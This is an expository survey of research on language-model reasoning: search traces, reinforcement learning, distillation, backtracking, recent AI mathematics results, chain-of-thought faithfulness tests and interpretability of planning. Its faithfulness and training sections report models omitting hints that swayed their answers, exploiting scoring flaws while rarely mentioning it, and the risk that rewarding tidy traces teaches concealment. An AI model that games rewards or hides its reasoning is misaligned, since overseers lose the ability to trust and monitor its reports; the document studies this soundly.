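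- After examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had, or more.
- After examples with all four habits but only wrong answers, it did just as well as after examples with right answers.
- After examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length as real reasoning, it stayed at roughly 30 to 35 per cent.

The result with wrong answers makes sense if the model first learns from the examples that it can give up on an approach and try another, and then learns from the rewards which attempts work. A record of a failed search can therefore be useful, at least when a program can check the model's later attempts.

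When the examples contained all four habits, training with outcome rewards strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Early in training it would write, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one. The reward doesn't require the model to write down judgements like "too high".

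Gandhi and colleagues then looked for the same habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of web text meant for training models on mathematics. Even in these collections, backtracking and checking were infrequent. The researchers picked out documents that contained the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown. A control set of documents with little sign of the habits, rewritten the same way, helped much less.

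This is good evidence that a small amount of text about searching can determine whether outcome rewards work. The control set makes it unlikely that the rewriting alone explains the gain, although the larger Qwen model may have made the habits more prominent than they were in the original pages. The experiments cover two small models and one game, which mostly involves trying combinations and giving up on them. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

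### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Gandhi and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. GRPO gives some reason to think so, since a model trained with it learns nothing about solving a question if every attempt fails.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the base model's good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had reduced the variety of its attempts.

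A model that gets very many attempts at a problem can reach the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Somebody has to read the solutions to find out whether the model solved the problem.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and found that it could then solve some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

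Both results are possible because habits can build on each other. Suppose a solution requires three changes of approach, and the base model makes each one 5 per cent of the time. It will find the solution about once in 8,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each chance to 50 per cent, the model will find it about once in eight. The base model could already make each change, but a few hundred attempts would probably not have shown all three together. In this example, whether training "added" the solution depends on how many of the base model's attempts one counts.

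Qin and colleagues' results on Countdown support both sides of the argument. Their direct model mostly got faster at problems it could already solve, while their backtracking model outperformed the search it had learned from.

### Passing the traces on to other models

Once one model has learned to reason at length, developers can train others on its traces. Guo and colleagues did this with several smaller models, which then reasoned better than before. This distillation can require little data. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 800 carefully chosen solutions, and it beat models trained on about a hundred times as many examples. They argue that a well-trained model already contains the mathematical knowledge and mainly needs examples of how to use it.

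Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) studied which features of such traces matter. A model trained on traces with wrong answers did nearly as well as one trained on traces with correct answers, but results got much worse when the researchers deleted or shuffled the steps. They concluded that structure matters more than content. Gandhi and colleagues see their result with wrong answers as an extension of this work. The order of steps shows when to check something and when to go back, and shuffling removes that information.

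*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely distilled models copy their teacher. GPT-5 sorted 410,991 sentences from 15 models into types such as analysing a problem, exploring ideas and verifying results. The types come mostly from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people thinking aloud about mathematics. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on about 86 per cent of a test set. The table shows how the text of four of the models divides among these types.

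| Model | Analysing | Exploring | Carrying out steps | Verifying | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 9.2% | 36.4% | 10.2% | 9,250 |
| Distilled from R1, 32 billion parameters | 25.2% | 10.9% | 36.5% | 10.7% | 9,598 |
| Distilled from R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 26.9% | 13.2% | 34.4% | 11.4% | 9,897 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, not a reasoning model | 22.8% | 0.9% | 45.6% | 3.4% | 700 |

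Even the smallest distilled model divides its text among reasoning steps in much the same way as DeepSeek-R1, but it may not explore the right ideas. What a model does after exploring also seems to matter. Li and colleagues found that models more often went on to assess their progress or analyse the problem again in correct solutions, and were more likely to keep calculating or stop early in incorrect ones. A model could copy the amount of exploration and still be bad at deciding what to do with the results.

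### Backtracking that doesn't help

Reconsidering earlier work is useful only if the model does it at the right time. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model score how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work, then compared correct and incorrect traces.

Nearly all the traces contained some backtracking, and it tended to start sooner in correct ones. At a moderate threshold, the first backtrack on the 2024 problems came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. The difference was bigger in the last twentieth of the traces, where backtracks made up 4 to 5 per cent of lines in correct traces and 21 to 25 per cent in incorrect ones. Incorrect traces also had more clusters of backtracks, with an average of about 4.7 per trace compared with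 1.8 in correct ones.

One incorrect trace shows what such a cluster looks like. The model is trying to find a number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². It writes −16 where the calculation should give −17, and concludes that there is no solution. Then it cites a theorem that guarantees one, writes "Wait, wait", and concludes that it must have made a mistake when expanding the expression. This reasoning is sensible and locates the error correctly, but the trace still ends with 134, when the right answer is 110.

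The main comparison pools easy and hard problems, so some of the difference may arise because hard problems cause both more backtracking and more failures. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the same general pattern in 11 other combinations of model and problem set. They suggest stopping a trace early when backtracks cluster. A simple limit on length also works fairly well. Dropping the 2024 traces over 12,000 words removed 30 per cent of the traces and raised accuracy from 73.2 per cent to 80.6 per cent among those that remained.

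Outcome rewards do little to prevent pointless searching. A correct answer receives full reward whether the model reaches it after one detour or after 30, provided it stays within the length limit. Developers can penalize length, but a shorter search isn't necessarily better directed. Guo and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes produced far too much reasoning for simple questions.

### A forecast and what happened next

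If models can produce their own search traces, the gaps in the human record might not limit them. Gowers's forecast of September 2025 allows a partial test of this. He thought the available data suited a method he called guess and check, in which the model makes an intelligent guess at the object it needs, tests it, and guesses again if it fails. Published proofs make mathematicians appear to work this way because they leave out how people examine each failed guess and use it to improve the next one.

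He predicted that models would become very good at questions that an expert with good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, and would struggle with most others, including research problems. He allowed that they might sometimes spot an easy argument that experts had missed. He thought much of this also applied to systems trained by reinforcement learning, though for slightly different reasons.

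Models soon began to produce research results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI models. Mathematicians had picked questions unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May, Gowers reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had taken under two hours to produce a result he would consider "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026).

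Around the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Willison (2026), the company said that the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000. In one of the problems, every pair of guests at a party has one of k possible relationships, and the goal is to find the smallest number of guests that guarantees that some three of them all have the same relationship with each other. For two relationships, the number is six. The new proof shows that it grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had worked on this problem and hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

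The forecast was therefore wrong about research problems, at least for the following year. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, notes that nearly all the most famous successes are examples or counterexamples, which show that some object exists, often one that disproves a general claim. Models have also proved difficult general theorems, but most of these are less notable than the best examples they have found.

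He doubts that the form of the statement is the real explanation, because almost all mathematical research involves finding things that exist. Even a proof by induction may require finding a stronger statement that is easier to prove. He guesses that models do best when success comes from trying many ideas, not all of them new, until one works. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and keep trying after a huge number of failures. He writes that experts are often amazed by a new solution, but then decide on closer reading that a suitable person with the right small hint could have found it quite easily.

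The Next Web reports that Gowers thinks models still lack a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere or should be dropped. When he worked on open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its output often included a supposed reduction of the question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress. One possible cause he gives is that models learn from tidy proofs that don't show how they were found. Another is that a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning which ideas to drop. The second cause would remain even if every mathematician published their failed attempts. One remedy he suggests is to penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends.

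Not everyone would describe the successes as the result of trying many things. One famous result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an opinion that the model was "highly unlikely" to have found it "by brute force". That doesn't contradict Gowers, since a model can make many attempts and still choose each one intelligently. We would need to see the failed attempts to tell how well it chose.

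Models' failed attempts are mostly missing from the public record. Quanta Magazine quotes Tao as saying that the models' successes are scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures". A list of ten solved problems doesn't show how many others the model tried and failed to solve, just as a published proof doesn't show the mathematician's dead ends. Without knowing the number of failures, it is hard to say whether models are good at choosing promising ideas or just try many of them.

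The results of 2026 refute the claim that models can't do research mathematics without a better record of how people do it. It is still unknown whether such a record would help, because nobody has compared models trained with and without one. Outsiders also don't know what data the successful models learned from, which might have included reasoning by experts as well as traces from earlier models.

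Successes in mathematics also don't show what would happen where answers are harder to check. Guo and colleagues say their method depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks like writing. For those tasks they used human-made training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Willison quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who in July 2025 listed unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles to autonomous research.

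Even in mathematics, a proof is harder to check than a number. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT on an optimisation problem that had been open for 42 years. It kept giving him incorrect proofs with useful parts, and he checked each one, kept what was right and fed it back. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Programs can do some of this checking, but Nature reports that language models still miss many errors in proofs and flag some that don't exist, and that researchers consider it safer to translate a proof into Lean. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so an expert still has to judge which parts of a failed attempt are worth keeping.

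## Whether a written trace shows how the answer was reached

A written trace can leave out part of how a model reached its answer, because the model computes each token inside its network and may not write down the intermediate steps. In the path-star experiment, for instance, GPT-2 seems to have learned to work backwards from the goal, although it wrote only the forward path. Yet developers who train one model on another's traces treat them as a record of how the first model solved its problems, as do researchers who count how often a model backtracks.

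*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a model remembers from its training data how to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, and then writes out a search that arrives at that solution. Every line may be true even though the search did not produce the answer. A reader can't detect this from the text alone, so researchers change the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

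### Planting a hint

The most common test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researchers assume that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

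Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. Among cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since the first test.

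The judging method also affects the results within Young's study. The first column of figures below comes from Claude, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second comes from a program that searched each trace for words such as "professor" and sent traces with none of these words to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
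|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data on the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion, which may explain the gap of 43 points in the second row. The choice of judge also changes which model looks best, as Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by keywords and panel but seventh by Claude. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the instructions to the judge. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful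 ones.

Anyone who reads only the final answer learns much less. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Position* (2025), which argues against reading such text as thinking, adds that companies often show users a summary instead of the trace itself.

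The hint test can show that a trace left out something that affected the answer. Any single case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is unsure may change its answer for other reasons. If it switches at random from the right option to one of the three wrong ones, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments in favour of C, and the arguments it finds then determine its answer. The trace could report those arguments accurately and omit only why the model looked for them. That omission would still matter for training data, because it leaves out the judgement about which option to pursue.

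### Cutting the trace short

A second kind of test changes the trace and leaves the question alone. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. According to Young, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model was using that part of the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

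Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the trace after every sentence by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and making the model answer at once. This gave them a sequence of provisional answers, starting with the one the model gave without any reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

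Those averages combine four very different tasks. The table shows how often the provisional answer stayed the same from beginning to end.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of several software tools | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Write a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Solve a mathematics problem with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

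On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B changed its provisional answer about seven times per trace and GPT-OSS-20B about 13 times, although many of these changes lasted only a sentence or two. So "decide early" describes fairly well how these models pick a tool, but not how they do mathematics.

The paper's title also says that models "explain later", but the evidence for that is less direct. A model that has found (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) may go on to check that it has used each number once. The check succeeds and the answer stays the same, but it might have changed if the check had failed. To see how much the later text mattered, Datta and colleagues trained a simple program to stop the reasoning once the answer looked settled. With Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per problem and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Saving 1,000 tokens on the mathematics problems reduced accuracy by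 roughly 4 per cent. These small losses suggest that most, but not all, of the later text was unnecessary.

A reasoning model may be close to deciding whether to call a tool before it writes anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that tries to read information from the numbers inside a network. The probe could predict whether the model would call a tool from its internal state before its visible thinking began. The researchers then pushed that state towards or away from a tool call, which changed some of the decisions and also affected the chain of thought. A push in an unrelated direction changed none of the decisions, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

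### Traces from the wrong maze

Even if a model needs its trace, the trace may not help for the reason a reader would expect. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with the kind of maze traces that Lehnert and colleagues used. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the A-star algorithm searching for a path, and the path. Because the traces follow exact rules, a program could check whether every step in a model's trace was one that A-star could have taken.

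Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sets of 500,000 mazes. In some sets, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace for a different one. The trace still looked like an A-star search, but its walls, start and goal belonged to the other maze. Each example still ended with a correct path for its own maze. The table gives the share of new mazes for which each model found a legal path to the goal.

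| Training mazes | Traces in the training data | New mazes without loops | New mazes that may have loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| May have loops | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% |
| May have loops | From other mazes | 45.8% | 89.1% |

The irrelevant traces worked as well as the correct ones, and much better in the last row. The models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, so they must have found the path in some way the text did not show.

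Models trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones when they solved a familiar kind of maze. In the two main experiments, 97.7 per cent of correct paths followed a valid trace for mazes without loops, and 81.1 per cent did for the others. The share fell as the problems got harder, to 51.8 per cent in a separate experiment on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data. However, the checker counts a trace as invalid if it contains a single illegal step, even if the thousands of tokens around it are correct.

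In these mazes, most of the benefit of training on traces remained when the traces could not have taught the model how to search the maze it was given. So when a model trained on search traces beat one trained only on paths in the earlier experiments, that alone does not show that it learned the search procedure from the traces. Extra tokens also give a model more computation before it has to answer, whatever their content. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens may work like additions to the prompt, which can make a right answer more likely even if they make no sense to a reader.

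*State over Tokens* (2025) describes the text a network has already written as a way to carry information from one round of computation to the next, since the network starts a new round for each token. The information a word carries for the network can differ from the word's meaning in English.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried moving only some of the traces. A small proportion of wrong traces lowered accuracy, but as the proportion grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible reason is that a model can learn either to use a trace's content or to ignore it, but a mixture of correct and wrong traces makes both harder.

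These results don't show that the content of traces never matters. They come from models of about 380 million parameters with no general training, working on one formal task. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters, but content did matter in experiments on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues lost much of their gain on school word problems when they paired inferred thoughts with unrelated text. In the Countdown experiments, meaningless filler did not prepare Llama for reinforcement learning the way real reasoning did, and Dacheng Li's group found that shuffled steps made poor training data. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text doesn't need to have a meaning people can read.

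### Other answers within reach

If part of the work happens inside the network, the network might also contain options that the model never writes down, even where the text goes straight to an answer. That would be useful to anyone looking for abandoned branches.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues first had to establish what else a model might have answered. They used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which goes through one trace token by token. At each position, the researchers substitute other likely tokens, let the model finish from there many times, and count the final answers. This gives a probability for each answer at each point in the trace. Analysing one trace this way can take millions of tokens.

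One of the problems is to find the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a profit of 10 per cent. The correct answer is a profit of 3 per cent. The small Llama model in the study correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and ended with a loss of 3 per cent. The model still had a fair chance of reaching the right answer until it wrote "loss", after which it had almost none.

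Zur and colleagues tried to push the model back to the right answer. They took the average internal state over 500 attempts that ended in that answer, subtracted the average over 500 that ended in another, and added the difference to the model's state as it wrote. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and hardly ever after it. For this answer, success correlated at 0.57 with the probability the answer already had. This kind of intervention seems to work mainly before the model has settled on an answer.

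They then trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities of different answers from Llama's internal state at a single token. The average error was 0.11, where zero is perfect and always predicting the most common answer gives 0.85. A probe that used the internal states of a different model, Gemma, as it read the same text had an error of 0.19. So most of the information the probe needed was in the text, but Llama's internal state seemed to contain some more.

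The study is small, with four problems for the intervention and ten for the probe, and the researchers tested the probe on held-back positions in the traces, not on new problems. Llama is also the larger of the two models, which might explain some of its advantage. Even a perfect probe would show only how likely the model was to end up at each answer, not whether it had compared the answers or why one was more likely than the others.

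*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked more directly for a second route. It tested models on graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, none of which shared any nodes, to see whether a model writing one correct path also held information about the other. The model that solved the task more reliably also held more information about the different branches. This suggests that such information can accompany success, but a correlation across two models can't show that one causes the other.

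### Rhymes chosen in advance

A poet who needs a rhyme often picks the last word of a line first and then writes the rest of the line to lead to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a simplified copy of the network's computations built from *features*, internal signals that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word.

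When the model reached the end of a line, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote any of the next line. If the first line ended in "night", for example, these might be features for "light" and "sight". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for one word and activated another in its place, the next line ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, because it shows that the model used the information and did not just contain it.

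The features belong to the researchers' approximation of the network, which may miss part of what the network does. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes the study as qualitative, and uses simpler methods to look for the same behaviour in many models. Its authors could change the rhyme a model produced, or the answer it gave to a question, by steering the model's internal state. They link this to the hint tests, reasoning that if a model argues for an answer someone suggested to it, that answer must already have been influencing the model when the argument began.

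Having several rhymes available is very different from considering several approaches to a problem. The poem experiment doesn't show that the model compared the candidate rhymes, and there is no record of why it used one rather than another.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a clearer test, because a researcher can work out what a good player should look at. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because they judged these most likely to require looking ahead.

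Their main method, *activation patching*, works like this:

1. They take a puzzle and make a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that affects which move is best.
2. They run the network on both versions.
3. They run it on the original again, but replace the internal values for one square with those from the altered version.
4. If the network becomes much less confident in the right move, that square held information it needed.

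Suppose White moves, Black replies, and White moves again. The square where White's second move lands was unusually important, although that move was two turns away. Replacing the values for this square lowered the odds of the right first move enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Replacing the values for the most important square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the ones where White's first and second moves land, would reduce the same 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

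A probe could also identify White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe found just the square where the move lands only 15 per cent of the time. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the later square to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this connection had an effect large enough that it would lower a 50 per cent probability of the correct move to 18 per cent or less.

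The network had learned this without seeing a written line of play. It was trained to match the conclusions of searches run by an earlier version of Leela. A network that learns only from the results of searches can therefore reproduce some of the search procedure, at least in a game with huge amounts of data.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some positions, habits learned in training override the network's look-ahead, so someone who found the right continuation inside the network could still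 be wrong about what it would play.

### When training rewards the trace itself

Valmeekam and colleagues note that developers using outcome supervision typically put no direct pressure on the text before the answer, so a model gets the same reward for a messy trace as for a clear one. Feedback on individual steps, such as from a process reward model, does put direct pressure on that text.

Suppose a grader reads the trace and gives a higher reward when the reasoning looks careful. A model can get that reward by reasoning more carefully, or by writing text that looks more careful while it reaches its answers as before. Training makes both more probable, because the grader can't tell them apart. The danger is greater if the grader penalises a bad habit that also helps the model get a high score for its answers. Giving up the habit would then lower that score. If the model kept the habit but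 stopped mentioning it, it would avoid the penalty and keep the score, and the trace would look better while being less informative.

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its accuracy. This is a mild example of feedback on presentation, and it shows that the text a reader prefers isn't always the text that helps the model most.

A trace may not stay informative even if training leaves it alone. In another result that Young reports, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where a model could get a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases. Valmeekam and colleagues also continued training their maze models with rewards for correct paths only. In the model trained on correct traces of mazes that may have loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from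 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the model trained on mazes without loops, nearly all the traces for familiar mazes stayed valid. Rewards for answers can thus make a trace depart from the procedure it seems to describe, but they don't always.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for checking what models do. Valmeekam and colleagues think relying on traces in safety-critical work is unwise and would rather verify the answers. Young cites Baker and colleagues' opposing argument that a trace can help spot bad behaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything that happens inside the model. A developer who wants to train other models on traces has good reason to reward clear ones, but doing so makes them less reliable as evidence of how the first model worked.

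The hint tests resemble Maier's two-cord experiment, in which most people did not mention the moving cord that had helped them. In both cases, the explanation can sound complete but leave out something the experimenter knows was important. However, people gave Maier their explanations afterwards, whereas a model writes its trace before the answer and can use it along the way, which makes the trace more like a think-aloud protocol. Researchers can also ask a model the same question again without it remembering the first time, rewrite its thoughts halfway through, or change one number inside it, none of which they can do with a person. Claims about a model's trace are therefore much easier to test, though the comparison gives no reason to trust either kind of report more than the other.

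## Signals of judgement that experts do not put into words

Think-aloud protocols and chains of thought miss any judgement that a person or a model never puts into words. Experts also reveal judgement through which options they choose, when they hesitate, where they look and what they delete. Researchers can record this behaviour without asking for reasons, but they then have to infer the judgement behind it.

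### Choices between two options

A researcher can show an expert two options, record which one the expert prefers, and repeat this with many pairs. A statistical model then gives each option a score that fits the choices as well as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose molecules A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model predicts that an expert will prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. It also predicts that the expert will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

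Medicinal chemists regularly decide which compounds to make and test next, relying partly on an intuition that takes years to develop. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists imagined they were early in the search for a drug and said which of two molecules they would follow up. The question was deliberately vague so that they would answer quickly and from gut feeling. A neural network trained on these choices learned to score molecules from their structure, so it can also score molecules that no chemist has seen.

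Before the main study, Choung and colleagues gave the same 200 pairs of molecules to everyone in a group of 9 chemists, then did the same with a group of 14. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The first group scored 0.40 and the second 0.32, so two chemists picked the same molecule in roughly 70 per cent of pairs in the first group and 66 per cent in the second. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier choices, scoring about 0.6 when 20 of the pairs were repeated.

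Disagreement among chemists limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If, on every pair, four chemists in five made the same choice, two chemists chosen at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, and nobody could predict a single chemist's choice with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The network's AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 after 1,000 choices to just over 0.74 after 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out. After the first batch, the researchers mostly picked pairs for which the network's predictions were uncertain, so the test pairs were probably harder than average.

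Known chemical measures each explained little of the variation in the scores. The closest was a standard formula for how much a molecule resembles existing drugs. Its correlation with the scores was at most 0.4, which would account for about 16 per cent of the variation. Choung and colleagues conclude that the scores add something that existing measures lack, but they compared the measures one at a time, and several together could explain much more.

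They also looked at molecules that passed Novartis's own filters for bad compounds but that the network scored poorly. In the four examples they show, the problem seemed to be general, such as too much complexity or an awkward mix of features, which they say would be difficult to write as a rule. This reading is subjective, but it fits Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge.

The scores are reliable only for molecules similar to the ones the chemists compared. A program that generated molecules to maximize the score started to produce strange or even invalid ones unless the researchers stopped it in time. The same reward hacking occurs with process reward models.

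The main study also pools the choices of 35 chemists as if one person had made them. No two chemists saw the same pair, so an inconsistency could mean that they disagreed or that one of them answered carelessly. Each choice includes a rejected molecule, but the researchers' software supplied it, so the data doesn't show which molecules the chemists would have thought of and dismissed themselves.

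### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Experts make most of their choices without being given two options to compare. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, and *inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards, looking for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. A model that has learned what an expert was trying to achieve can work out a move in a new situation, where a model that has only copied the expert's moves may fail.

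The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons:

- A reward that is the same for everything fits any behaviour, because nothing the expert does could be a mistake.
- Doubling all the rewards makes no difference to which behaviour is best.
- Two really different goals can lead to the same behaviour in the situations that someone has observed.

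The third problem, that the same choice can fit more than one explanation, is the most serious for anyone who wants to capture judgement. Suppose a make-24 player with 4, 9, 10 and 13 chooses 13 − 9 = 4 over 13 + 9 = 22. The player may like small numbers, or may like factors of 24. More choices that fit both explanations don't help to tell them apart. If the player later picks a step that gives 8 over one that gives 5, the second explanation becomes more likely.

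*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the application at hand. It causes problems when a model later faces situations in which they lead to different results. Observing an expert on several different tasks or combining different kinds of data can rule out some candidates, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

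Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, applied the idea to chains of thought. They trained two language models against each other. One solves problems, and the other, the *discriminator*, reads a solution and estimates at each token the probability D that it comes from an expert and not from the first model. The reward for the token is

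reward = log D − log(1 − D)

If the discriminator rates an expert as three times as likely as the model to have written a passage, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. If it rates them as equally likely, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. The model then trains to increase its reward, the discriminator trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. This gives feedback on every token without anyone labelling steps.

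The "experts" in the experiments were the people who wrote the solutions to GSM8K's school word problems. The table shows the share of new problems that the same models solved on a single attempt after each of three kinds of training.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the written solutions | Trained with the learned reward | Trained with rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 54% | 51% | 80% |
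| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 55% | 32% | 57% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55% | 49% | 73% |

The learned reward beat plain imitation for only one of the four models, and rewards for right answers did best every time. The learned reward would therefore be most useful where no program can check the answer, but these experiments don't test such a case.

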